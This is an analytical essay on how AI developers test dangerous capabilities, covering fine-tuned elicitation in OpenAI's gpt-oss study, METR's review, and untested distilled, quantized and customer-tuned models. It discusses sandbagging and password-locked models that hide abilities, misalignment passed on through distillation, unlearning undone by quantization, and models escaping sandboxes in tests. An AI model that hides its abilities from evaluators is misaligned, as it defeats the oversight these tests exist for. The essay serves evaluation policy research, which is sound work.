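Removing refusals makes a model answer, but its answer may still be worse than the best it could produce. The extreme case is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on tests than in real conditions, so the results are misleading. Version 2 lists sandbagging as a topic for further research and sets no thresholds for it. Fine-tuning is an obvious remedy, because training on a graded task strengthens whatever raises the score.

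Experiments with models that researchers trained to hide an ability support this. In the 2024 study of password-locked models, fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often fully recovered the hidden ability. Reinforcement learning often worked when the testers had no demonstrations and could only score the model's answers. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) made the hidden ability harder to recover. Careful prompting still brought it out on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task only fine-tuning did.

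These results show that prompting can miss an ability a model certainly has. They don't show how often this happens in models that nobody has trained to hide anything, and abilities that become hidden naturally might be harder to bring out by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is also less dependable when testers can't supply good demonstrations, which is likely if a model's abilities exceed those of human experts.

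OpenAI partly concedes the point by calling any single attempt at elicitation a lower bound on a model's capability. But in the Frontier Governance Framework, it says some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold. Both can be true only if the tester leaves a margin. A lower bound of 50 cannot rule out a true maximum above 60 unless there is reason to think better methods would add less than 10 points. OpenAI says it includes "appropriate safety margins" but gives no figure. Past fine-tuning experiments are the natural source for one.

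### The gpt-oss experiments in biology

The fullest public evidence on how much fine-tuning adds comes from OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, the one case where its rule clearly calls for a fine-tuned test version. Wallace and colleagues trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, for biology and another for cybersecurity, using the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They did not train a copy for AI self-improvement, because they judged that the model was far from the High threshold in that area and that a moderate amount of extra training was unlikely to get it there.

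OpenAI trained the biology copy on specialist questions and laboratory material, with access to a web browser. It then compared the copy with human experts, its own o3 model and the best open-weight models of the time. The table combines the expert scores from the study and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned copy of gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
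| Long written questions on stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Hands-on ("tacit") knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA: repairing errors in published protocols | 42% (median); 54% (higher baseline) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

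OpenAI built the last test for this study. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures they had used in the laboratory that could not be found online, and described what would go wrong if someone made a particular mistake. This was meant to reduce the chance that a model had already seen the answers, as it may have with published protocols.

The fine-tuned copy did one point better than o3, which OpenAI had placed below High, on the tacit-knowledge test and worse on the others. In the model card, for which OpenAI tested the final release rather than a near-final version, o3 is ahead on that test too. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran further tests with OpenAI. On four automated tests, the copy did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. In a wider assessment, which included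 experts probing the model by hand, SecureBio rated the copy below o3 in reliability and depth.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browsing tool. OpenAI already uses a refusal-free version and the best available scaffolds in its ordinary tests of hosted models, so this supports its view that those measures reveal most of a model's capabilities. The effects of the tool and of training aren't perfectly separated, though, because the team also trained the model to use the browser better, and a test that relied on prompting would miss any gains from that training.

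The team also had several copies of the model answer a multiple-choice question and took the most common answer, but this did not raise scores. To check whether OpenAI had weakened the model by filtering hazardous material out of its pre-training data and cutting some biology data sets by about half, the team gave the same extra training to o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The two models reached similar scores in biology. Wallace and colleagues infer that an attacker may get no quick gains by putting the missing data back. But they didn't try it, and they also list further pre-training on the filtered documents as something that might raise the model's ability.

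### The gpt-oss experiments in cybersecurity

The team trained the cybersecurity copy on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking competition puzzles where the player must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test. The copy's score on these rose slightly, within the margin of error, and in the model card it was 3 percentage points below o3's. No version succeeded without help on five simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack from beginning to end.

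Fine-tuning added so little partly because the usual sources of improvement were missing. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained copy did not use its browser in 74% of cases, and browsing gave it useful information in only 4%. Most of its failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to use tools and carry out multi-step tasks, and training on extra puzzles did little to correct these faults.

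The team also trained a copy on a stronger model's successful solutions, and had gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. None of the extra methods added more than four percentage points.

Repeated attempts could help an attacker much more. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a puzzle on each try, a hundred independent tries give it a 63% chance of solving it at least once. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to gpt-oss's results and estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published software for flaws on a private machine, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention. Repeated attempts require no fine-tuning, so a hosted model's users can make them too, at least until the company notices. A test that allows only a few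 attempts may therefore understate what those users could achieve.

### OpenAI's verdict and the limits of the study

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiments and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after what the company called "robust fine-tuning". The ordinary version had also stayed below OpenAI's warning scores in all three tracked areas, so testing the fine-tuned version did not change the rating the model would have received.

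OpenAI also asked whether the release would make dangerous biological help easier to get than it already was. On most tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned copy of gpt-oss. The team had not given the other models the same training, so it probably underestimated how capable they could become and overestimated the danger gpt-oss added. But Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could take open-weight models past a threshold without any single release looking like a large step.

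The researchers acknowledge several limits to their result. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps. For example, it contained many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools, though other research had found that more elaborate software around a model improves its results. Some scores had margins of error several percentage points wide. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task, so a model could do well on them and still fail in a real laboratory, or do poorly on them and succeed there.

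How far the result applies to other models is even less certain. Wallace and colleagues expected only targeted gains because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. OpenAI trains its hosted reasoning models in a similar way, which is a reason to expect small gains in them too. But general weaknesses held back the cybersecurity copy, and a stronger model without them might benefit more from specialised training. The study tested one model, which was well short of the threshold in cybersecurity, so settling this would take similar experiments on several models of different strength, some of them near a threshold.

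### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as urgent. One of the three urgent recommendations it rejected was to use a stronger method on every test, letting the model make several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little from doing it everywhere.

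METR, which published its own account, made 17 of the recommendations and marked six as urgent. Seven were about drawing out more of the model's ability, six were about additional tests, three were requests for information, and one was a suggestion for reducing the risk. OpenAI counts nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's table shows eight, including five of the six urgent ones.

The recommendations had some effect on the experiment. METR had asked for training data closer to ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added a set of protocols with deliberate errors. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated how well models did, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. METR concentrated on ProtocolQA because o3 had fallen short of the experts on that test but beaten them on the other three biology tests. If OpenAI was rating o3 below High mainly because of that result, a fine-tuned copy of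 gpt-oss that did well on ProtocolQA might have to be rated High.

METR still objected that nobody outside OpenAI could check this reasoning. OpenAI has not published which expert scores a model must beat to count as High. On the tacit-knowledge test, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert but none matched the experts' most common answers, so a company could report the test as passed or failed depending on which baseline it used. When METR raised the subject again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the figures, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Without this information, the public can learn only that OpenAI judged the result to be low enough, even if the testing included fine-tuning and was very thorough.

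METR's review was also deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR reviewed a draft, a description of the training data and transcripts of tests, but did not run the experiments itself. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the post before publication. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but that OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the criteria for a High rating in the published paper and those in an earlier draft.

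OpenAI did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own research and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. The final model could be stronger than any copy OpenAI tested, even if nobody involved intended harm.

### The cost of training test copies

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a comment on Adler's essay *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that dangerous-capability tests would be worse than useless without fine-tuning. He didn't give his reasons there. Presumably he meant that a weak test does harm by reassuring people, since a company with a low score may take less care than one with no score. This seems too strong as a general claim, because companies that use weaker methods do sometimes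 reach a worrying conclusion. OpenAI, for example, made a refusal-free version of ChatGPT agent, and it treats that model as High in biology. Kokotajlo's point is stronger in cases like Heron's, where a score of 50 looks safe but may not be.

The main argument against fine-tuning models for safety tests is cost. To fully match the attacker that Wallace and colleagues assumed, a developer would have to spend a seven-figure sum on computing for each dangerous task. The training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, according to OpenAI, which comes to about $4.2 million at an assumed price of two dollars an hour. The test could therefore cost as much in computing as the final training run, at least for a model of that size. Wallace and colleagues don't say how much of the attacker's budget they used.

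Experts may be scarcer than computing power. The researchers note that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble the biology training data, and their new troubleshooting test needed a dozen experts just to set the human baseline. A company can reuse the data, tests and training system, so a second fine-tuned copy should cost less than the first, though the company would have to keep replacing tests as models master them.

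OpenAI has already shown that it can test a fine-tuned version of a hosted model. Before it trained gpt-oss, it tried the method on o4-mini, whose weights it has not released, and gave METR preliminary results and transcripts from the retrained copy. In the published paper, the retrained o4-mini appears only in the comparison on filtered data. The trial doesn't show that OpenAI could repeat the work for every release, but it weakens the argument that such tests are impractical for hosted models.

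Since July 2026, safety concerns have also made testing with fine-tuning harder. A copy trained to be as good as possible at hacking is itself dangerous, and OpenAI has tightened its rules for cybersecurity research since the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company now requires its strictest security for all cybersecurity work, and that in August many tasks involving its Astra model were still on hold until they met the new standard. Training a hacking copy would presumably fall under the same rules, which would make each test slower and more expensive.

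A developer can limit the expense by choosing which models to fine-tune for testing. If the threshold is 60, a model with a refusal-free score of 15 is so far below it that extra training is very unlikely to matter, and a model that scores 65 already needs safeguards. A training run is justified for a model that scores 50, because the extra training could push it over the threshold. Adler wrote that companies unable or unwilling to run the full tests could make many "middle-ground improvements". A rule that required fine-tuned tests only for models close to a threshold, whether or not the developer planned to release the weights, would be one such improvement.

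## Distilled, quantized and specialised models made by the developer

A demanding test of one model is more useful if the result also holds for models its developer makes from it. OpenAI relies on this in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which doesn't commit the company to testing every model it releases. When OpenAI makes a model from an earlier one, it usually keeps the earlier model's rating.

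### The scope rule and its footnote

OpenAI applies version 2 of its framework to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks of that threshold. A Safeguards Report is an internal OpenAI document that describes the protections around a model and how well they work.

OpenAI gives four examples of releases that the framework covers:

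- every frontier model that it plans to offer outside the company
- any system that carries out tasks on its own and substantially extends what such systems can do, even if only staff use it
- a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as publishing the weights, that makes the old reports no longer fit
- incremental updates and distilled models "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

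In a footnote to the last example, OpenAI says that models it distills, fine-tunes or quantizes from one it has found to be below High "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

This presumption is reasonable for most distilled and quantized models, such as Heron Mini, because they would not normally surpass the original. It is less reasonable for a model like Heron Code, which the developer fine-tuned to be better at something, but OpenAI applies it to distillation, quantization and fine-tuning alike.

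The footnote belongs to the passage on which models to test, so the more natural reading is that "safety measures" includes tests as well as safeguards, and OpenAI doesn't have to repeat the tests for derived models. The phrase could also mean safeguards only, in which case OpenAI might still test every derived model but add no new protections.

### How OpenAI would notice a gain

The presumption no longer applies when there is reason to believe a model has improved a lot. The most direct way to find out whether it has is to run the dangerous-capability tests, which the presumption lets OpenAI skip.

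Some signs of dangerous skill take less work to gather. A company that trains a model for sale measures it on ordinary benchmarks, and a jump in programming scores is a hint that hacking skill has grown too. The developer also knows what it trained the model on, so it can expect more dangerous skill from a version trained on virology papers than from one trained on customer-service chats. These signs probably work better for cybersecurity than for biology, because customers pay for good programming and companies measure it closely. Few commercial benchmarks would show that a model had become better at rescuing a failed virus culture.

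If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. But the group can only decide cases that somebody brings to it, and OpenAI doesn't say who must raise a doubt or what evidence they need. A product team that hasn't looked for a capability gain will have no evidence of one to report.

OpenAI could avoid most of this difficulty by running its automated evaluations on every derived model and saving the expert investigations for those that score higher than expected. It designed the automated evaluations to keep up with frequent releases, so the extra work should be modest. Version 2 requires them only for covered models.

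### Hard cases for the presumption

Suppose the refusal-free version of Heron had scored 58 on laboratory troubleshooting instead of 50, just under its developer's cutoff of 60. The developer then trains a version on biology papers and laboratory records and sells it to drug companies as Heron Bio, without testing it. Its true score is 62. Few people would call a gain of four points significant, so the footnote would not require testing. The scope rule would, because a biology version of a model that scored 58 clearly had a chance of reaching 60.

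The two passages conflict because the scope rule depends on how close a release may come to a threshold, while the footnote depends on how much the release has improved on its parent model. OpenAI qualifies the footnote with "in general" and "ordinarily", so the scope rule should prevail. The gpt-oss experiments found only small gains from specialised training, but they are weak evidence for a rule about every specialised model.

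A long series of small updates is harder to catch. Suppose Heron starts at 50 and the developer updates it four times, adding three points each time. No update looks significant next to the version before it, yet the last version scores 62. On a strict reading of the footnote, the exemption would end after the first update. It covers only models made from one that OpenAI "previously determined" to be below High, and no one has made that determination about an update that skipped the tests. On a looser reading, the exemption itself counts as a determination, so untested updates can continue indefinitely. Comparing every update with the last fully tested model would catch the cumulative change, but OpenAI does not require this, and it sets no limit on the time or the number of updates between full tests.

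A model can also be much more capable than its predecessor despite a small change in version number. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag hacking puzzles rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November. OpenAI had tested both models, so it detected this gain. The company also said it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, which is more cautious than the footnote.

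The footnote does not cover models whose parent is already at High or Critical, so only the scope rule applies to them. If OpenAI distills a High model and deploys the result with the same refusals and monitoring, the parent's Safeguards Report may well cover it. If OpenAI trains the distilled model to refuse less, that report no longer describes its protections. A model derived from a High parent can also reach Critical, a risk that a report written for High does not address. A model derived from a Critical parent cannot rise further in the same area, but it can in others.

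The opposite mistake is also possible, because a small model distilled from a parent model rated High may have lost enough ability to fall below High. Without testing it, the developer must either keep safeguards that may be unnecessary or drop them on a guess.

### From High to Critical

Models with a parent or close relative at High soon became common at OpenAI. The first model the company treated as High was ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, and the classification applied to biology and chemistry. In February 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex, a model specialised in programming, became the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. A month later, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described GPT-5.4 Thinking as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High in cybersecurity. A coding model had needed these safeguards before a general-purpose one did, as one would expect if training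 in programming also builds hacking skill.

In July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper version; and Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient. OpenAI treated all three as High in cybersecurity and biology, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra did. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attack code for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led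 tests, it also built an attack that escaped a browser's protective sandbox when the browser opened a file, and gained full control of a hardened operating system by combining several flaws.

OpenAI released the model two days later. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement.

The footnote exempts little, because OpenAI's main models are already rated High or above in two of the three tracked areas. It may still matter in the third, AI self-improvement. If OpenAI applies the footnote area by area, a version of Astra fine-tuned to do AI research would ordinarily need no further measures in that area.

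OpenAI does apply some of Astra's protections to models derived from it without waiting for their test results. After the Hugging Face break-in, it introduced encryption, tighter access and universal monitoring for internal work on Astra-based models.

### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI's treatment of weaker models has varied. On 14 April 2025, the day before it published version 2, it launched GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model "is not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate one (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). When GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT in May, OpenAI added that it brought no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound) and no new ways of interacting with a model (*OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*). OpenAI also said that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3 in intelligence.

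This is a fairly good argument about dangerous ability. OpenAI had placed o3 below High, so a weaker model should be below High as well. The comparison with o3 is a better reason than the label "frontier", which OpenAI never defines in version 2, giving only o1 and o3 as examples. OpenAI was also promoting GPT-4.1 as a substantial advance on GPT-4o in programming. In its own comparisons, paid graders preferred the websites GPT-4.1 built 80% of the time.

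The argument doesn't cover how the model behaves. According to the encyclopedia article *GPT 4.1*, two research teams independently found evidence that the model could be more misaligned than GPT-4o. It had mixed results against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. VentureBeat reported that it scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, behind o3 and GPT-4o-mini, but 0.96 on jailbreak prompts written by people.

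Version 2 would not clearly have required a published report. OpenAI promises to publish test results for "major deployments" but doesn't define that term either. A company could comply with the text and publish nothing by calling a model neither frontier nor major.

By 2026 OpenAI was reporting on much smaller changes. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October update to two existing models, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra. Both include new tests of refusals, jailbreaks and alignment. OpenAI also added an appendix to Astra's card for "dots", agents that run on the existing Astra model, because dots work for long periods and receive a stream of email. This fits the scope rule, which covers significant new features as well as new models.

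Outside evaluators retest updated models too. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute tested the original and updated models, with cyber safeguards off, on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both broke in. Running the same test on both versions of a model shows what an update has changed, as long as the test is hard enough for one of them to fail.

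### Tests on earlier checkpoints

Developers may also infer a model's safety from tests on an earlier version within a single release. The April 2025 Financial Times story about shorter testing times also reported that OpenAI often ran its safety tests on earlier checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and then trained the model further before launch. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched.

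That may have been true, but outsiders could not check it without scores for both versions. The gpt-oss experiments offer a rare comparison, although only of fine-tuned copies. On one biology test, the copies made from the near-final and final versions ranked differently against o3. The difference was small and did not affect the rating, but it could have if the model had been near a threshold.

Models also change after launch. OpenAI warns that the scores it gives for older models may come from later versions and differ from those it published at release. One product name may therefore refer to several sets of weights over time, and a system card describes only the ones that OpenAI tested.

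### The smaller models beside Astra

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI added to Astra's system card in September 2026, are the nearest real counterparts to Heron Mini. They are smaller members of the same family, and they show how much dangerous ability a cheaper model can retain, whatever method OpenAI used to train them. The table gives their scores on the four biology tests for High, with the warning score for each test. OpenAI gives two scores for Astra because Astra often refused to answer, and the second counts every refusal as a correct answer.

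| Biology test | Warning score | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as right | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

Luna scores lowest of the three on most of these tests, but it exceeds the warning score on two of them, and OpenAI treats it as High. On virology, it scores less than seven points below Astra.

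Astra's advantage is much larger in cybersecurity. On the set of recent V8 flaws, Astra succeeded on 31.5% of attempts, GPT-6 Sol on 5.5% at best, and Luna on none. In a test with 22 protected environments, Astra broke out of ten and the smaller models out of one each. Smaller models seem to keep much of their ability to answer questions but lose more of their ability to carry out long, difficult attacks. If so, a developer cannot use one overall estimate of how much weaker a small model is. OpenAI had reason to give the smaller models a lower rating than Astra in cybersecurity and the same rating in biology.

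Comparing scores can also mislead when models differ in how often they refuse. Astra's ordinary scores are lower than GPT-6 Sol's on ProtocolQA and far lower on hands-on knowledge, but counting refusals as correct answers reverses both results. A developer comparing a derived model with its parent on ordinary scores could therefore mistake a greater readiness to answer for a gain in capability, or miss a real gain because the derived model refuses more often.

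OpenAI skipped the separate biology tests for the Critical threshold on Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High threshold. This inference rests on measured scores, so it is sounder than assuming that a smaller model must be weaker. But it assumes that a model worse at troubleshooting laboratory work is also worse at biological design, which the Critical tests measure.

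The results for the other models give that assumption little support. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra and GPT-6 Sol scored almost the same on predicting how well altered virus shells would package, between 0.528 and 0.534, where the warning score was 0.6. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did better than both newer models on predicting how a bacterial virus and its host would evolve together. These models' ranking on one kind of biology test is a poor guide to their ranking on another. The decision on Luna was probably still right, because none of the three stronger models reached the warning score on any of the design tests.

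### Specialised models for security work

OpenAI also trains some models to be better at hacking, for companies that defend networks. It began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May 2026 (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August and GPT-6 Cyber in November.

GPT-5.6-Cyber shows that one round of training can change a model's ability and its willingness to answer by very different amounts. OpenAI told The Hacker News (2026) that it had built the model on GPT-5.6 Sol, trained it to find unknown flaws and chain exploits, and made it refuse fewer of the riskier requests that could serve either attack or defence. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the model answered 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests, compared with 1.5% for Sol, and OpenAI rated it High but not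 Critical.

The gain in ability looks much smaller. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw, OpenAI reports a best score of 30.3% for Sol and 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The comparison is rough because the two scores may come from different settings, but it is consistent with the gpt-oss result that extra training on hacking adds little to a model that has already had extensive reinforcement learning.

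GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra with its own system card. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November 2026, describes it as a model for finding and confirming exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same software. The model also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classified as high severity, and scored 48.5% on ExploitGym.

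The Linux comparison is between models a generation apart, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from specialising Astra and how much Astra could already do. That would require Astra's own score on the same tasks. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, which was almost inevitable because Astra was already rated Critical and the further training targeted the same skill.

The main difference in protection is who gets access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue gives them general models that refuse fewer requests for authorised defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives them the specialised models. GPT-6 Cyber went first to a select group of Red customers, and OpenAI says it will extend access to the rest. Under Version 2, trust in the people who have access can count as a safeguard, alongside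 refusals and monitoring. A report that relies heavily on the parent's refusals could not simply carry over to a child that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

In 2023, OpenAI promised to train a copy of a model for one kind of misuse and test it. These models also come close to that, though OpenAI now trains them as products. Tests of GPT-5.6-Cyber showed that specialised training had not raised Sol's abilities to Critical, at least with the amount of training OpenAI used. But OpenAI had released Sol a month earlier, so the result came too late to inform that release. Similarly, Astra had been out for two months when GPT-6 Cyber appeared. The evidence also covers only one of the three tracked areas.

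### What passes from parent to child

Developers usually worry that a derived model has gained something its parent lacked, but it can also inherit something that nobody found in the parent. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that distillation can pass on traits through data unrelated to them.

The team gave a model a liking for owls and had it produce long sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain number sequence and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

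They then repeated the experiment with a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. They filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The copy trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, while control models did so less than 1% of the time.

A short calculation shows why the subject of the data matters so little. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount, Δ. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by roughly JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output responds to each weight. The training step that closes this gap fastest is proportional to JᵀJΔ. Its overlap with the teacher's change is Δ·JᵀJΔ, which equals the squared length of JΔ and so cannot be negative. The step therefore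 moves the student partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst perpendicular to it, even if the inputs are only numbers.

The argument depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting point, and the effect mostly disappeared when they came from different base models. But a developer distilling within its own family of models may well be using two that share one, so it can't rely on clean training data to keep a fault in the larger model out of the smaller one. In the experiments, teachers passed on preferences and attitudes, not skill at dangerous tasks, so the results are more relevant to alignment tests than to capability thresholds.

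Quantization can bring back an ability that a developer has tried to remove. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests "unlearning", extra training meant to make a model forget chosen material. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's general usefulness, models retained on average 21% of the material they were supposed to forget. After conversion to 4 bits, they retained 83%. These methods change each weight only slightly, so rounding to one of 16 values often gives the old and new weights the same value. The quantized model is then almost the same as a quantized copy of the model before unlearning.

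This is an exception to the idea that a quantized model is at most as capable as its parent. If a developer used unlearning to bring a model below High, the footnote would exempt a 4-bit version that had regained most of the knowledge. The exception is narrow because quantization can restore an ability only if the developer hid or removed it through small changes to the weights.

Safeguards can also weaken slightly in smaller models. In OpenAI's tests on requests for severe biological harm, Astra and GPT-6 Sol responded safely 99.8% of the time and Luna 98.5% of the time. Luna failed about seven times as often, although all three failed rarely and OpenAI ran the tests without its other protections. On cybersecurity conversations drawn from real use, the rates were 97.0% for Astra, 95.7% for Sol and 95.1% for Luna. A capability evaluation would not reveal these differences, so a small model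 needs its own safeguard tests even when its parent is clearly more capable.

### Distillation by outsiders

Version 2 of the framework applies to OpenAI's own deployments, so it does not cover models that others distill from OpenAI's, such as one that another company trains on ChatGPT's answers. In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of the Chinese company DeepSeek using its models' outputs in this way. OpenAI can limit or close accounts that collect answers on a large scale, but it can't test the resulting model before release. Whoever trains the model also chooses which answers to use, and can leave out every refusal.

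## Models fine-tuned by customers

A customer of a fine-tuning service usually doesn't hold the model's weights, because the provider trains, stores and runs the customer's version. The provider can therefore check that version at several points, even though the customer chooses what the model learns. By contrast, a company that trains its own model on ChatGPT's answers keeps the result on its own machines.

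### From upload to use

Suppose the drug company from the earlier example wants Heron to write up experiments in its house style. It collects examples, each with a prompt and the answer it would like, sets some aside for testing and uploads the rest. OpenAI accepts a job with as few as ten examples, though its guide *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends starting with 50 good ones. The company then picks a model to train, either one of the provider's or a version the company has already tuned. Small changes can therefore build up over many rounds, like the updates that took Heron from 50 to 62.

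The provider screens the examples before training. According to *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide to the other main method, automated screening begins when the customer starts the job. Training then takes minutes or hours. In a supervised job, OpenAI saves a copy of the model after each pass through the data and lets the customer use any of the last three.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, which can be a program or another model. The grader's scores determine which answers training rewards, so the uploaded file is only part of what shapes the model.

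When training ends, OpenAI tests the new model's answers in 13 categories, including hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, propaganda and illicit activity. Each category has a pass mark. If too many answers fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. If the model passes, the customer can use it, and OpenAI advises the customer to run its own evaluations as well. If a customer pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job, OpenAI screens the saved copy for safety before anyone can use it.

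These checks test whether a model is willing to produce harmful content, not how capable it is. OpenAI's example of the illicit category is instructions for shoplifting. No category measures skill in virology, hacking or AI research, so a version of Heron that had become much better at rescuing a failed virus culture could pass all 13.

### Checks at other providers

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, described a similar system in *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was among the most advanced models its customers could fine-tune. Before training, Microsoft checks the data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness, and the job fails if the material is too severe. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and blocks it if the rate of harmful answers is too high. Customers can't change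 the thresholds.

Microsoft runs these tests in a private workspace and keeps only the result of whether the model is deployable. This protects the customer's confidential data, but it also prevents Microsoft from later searching the answers for patterns across many customers' models.

Google lets customers fine-tune its Gemini models through Google Cloud. An automatic evaluation after training is optional, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from several developers, and in 2024 Anthropic made Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, available for fine-tuning there.

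Newer services leave more of the process to the customer. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker lets customers write their own training code and call four operations on rented machines: generate text, compute how the weights should change, update them, and save the result. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* is similar, and the customer also writes the training loop. Screening is harder on these services because the customer's code can decide what to train on next during the run, so the provider may never receive a complete data set to inspect in advance.

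A check on Tinker would catch customers who damage a model's safety behaviour by accident. But because both companies work with open-weight models, a determined attacker could fine-tune the same model elsewhere.

### Which models customers can tune in late 2026

OpenAI is withdrawing from self-service fine-tuning. It closed the platform to new customers on 7 May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. From 2 July it accepted new jobs only from organisations that had used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will stop accepting new jobs on 6 January 2027. OpenAI gave no reason in the notice.

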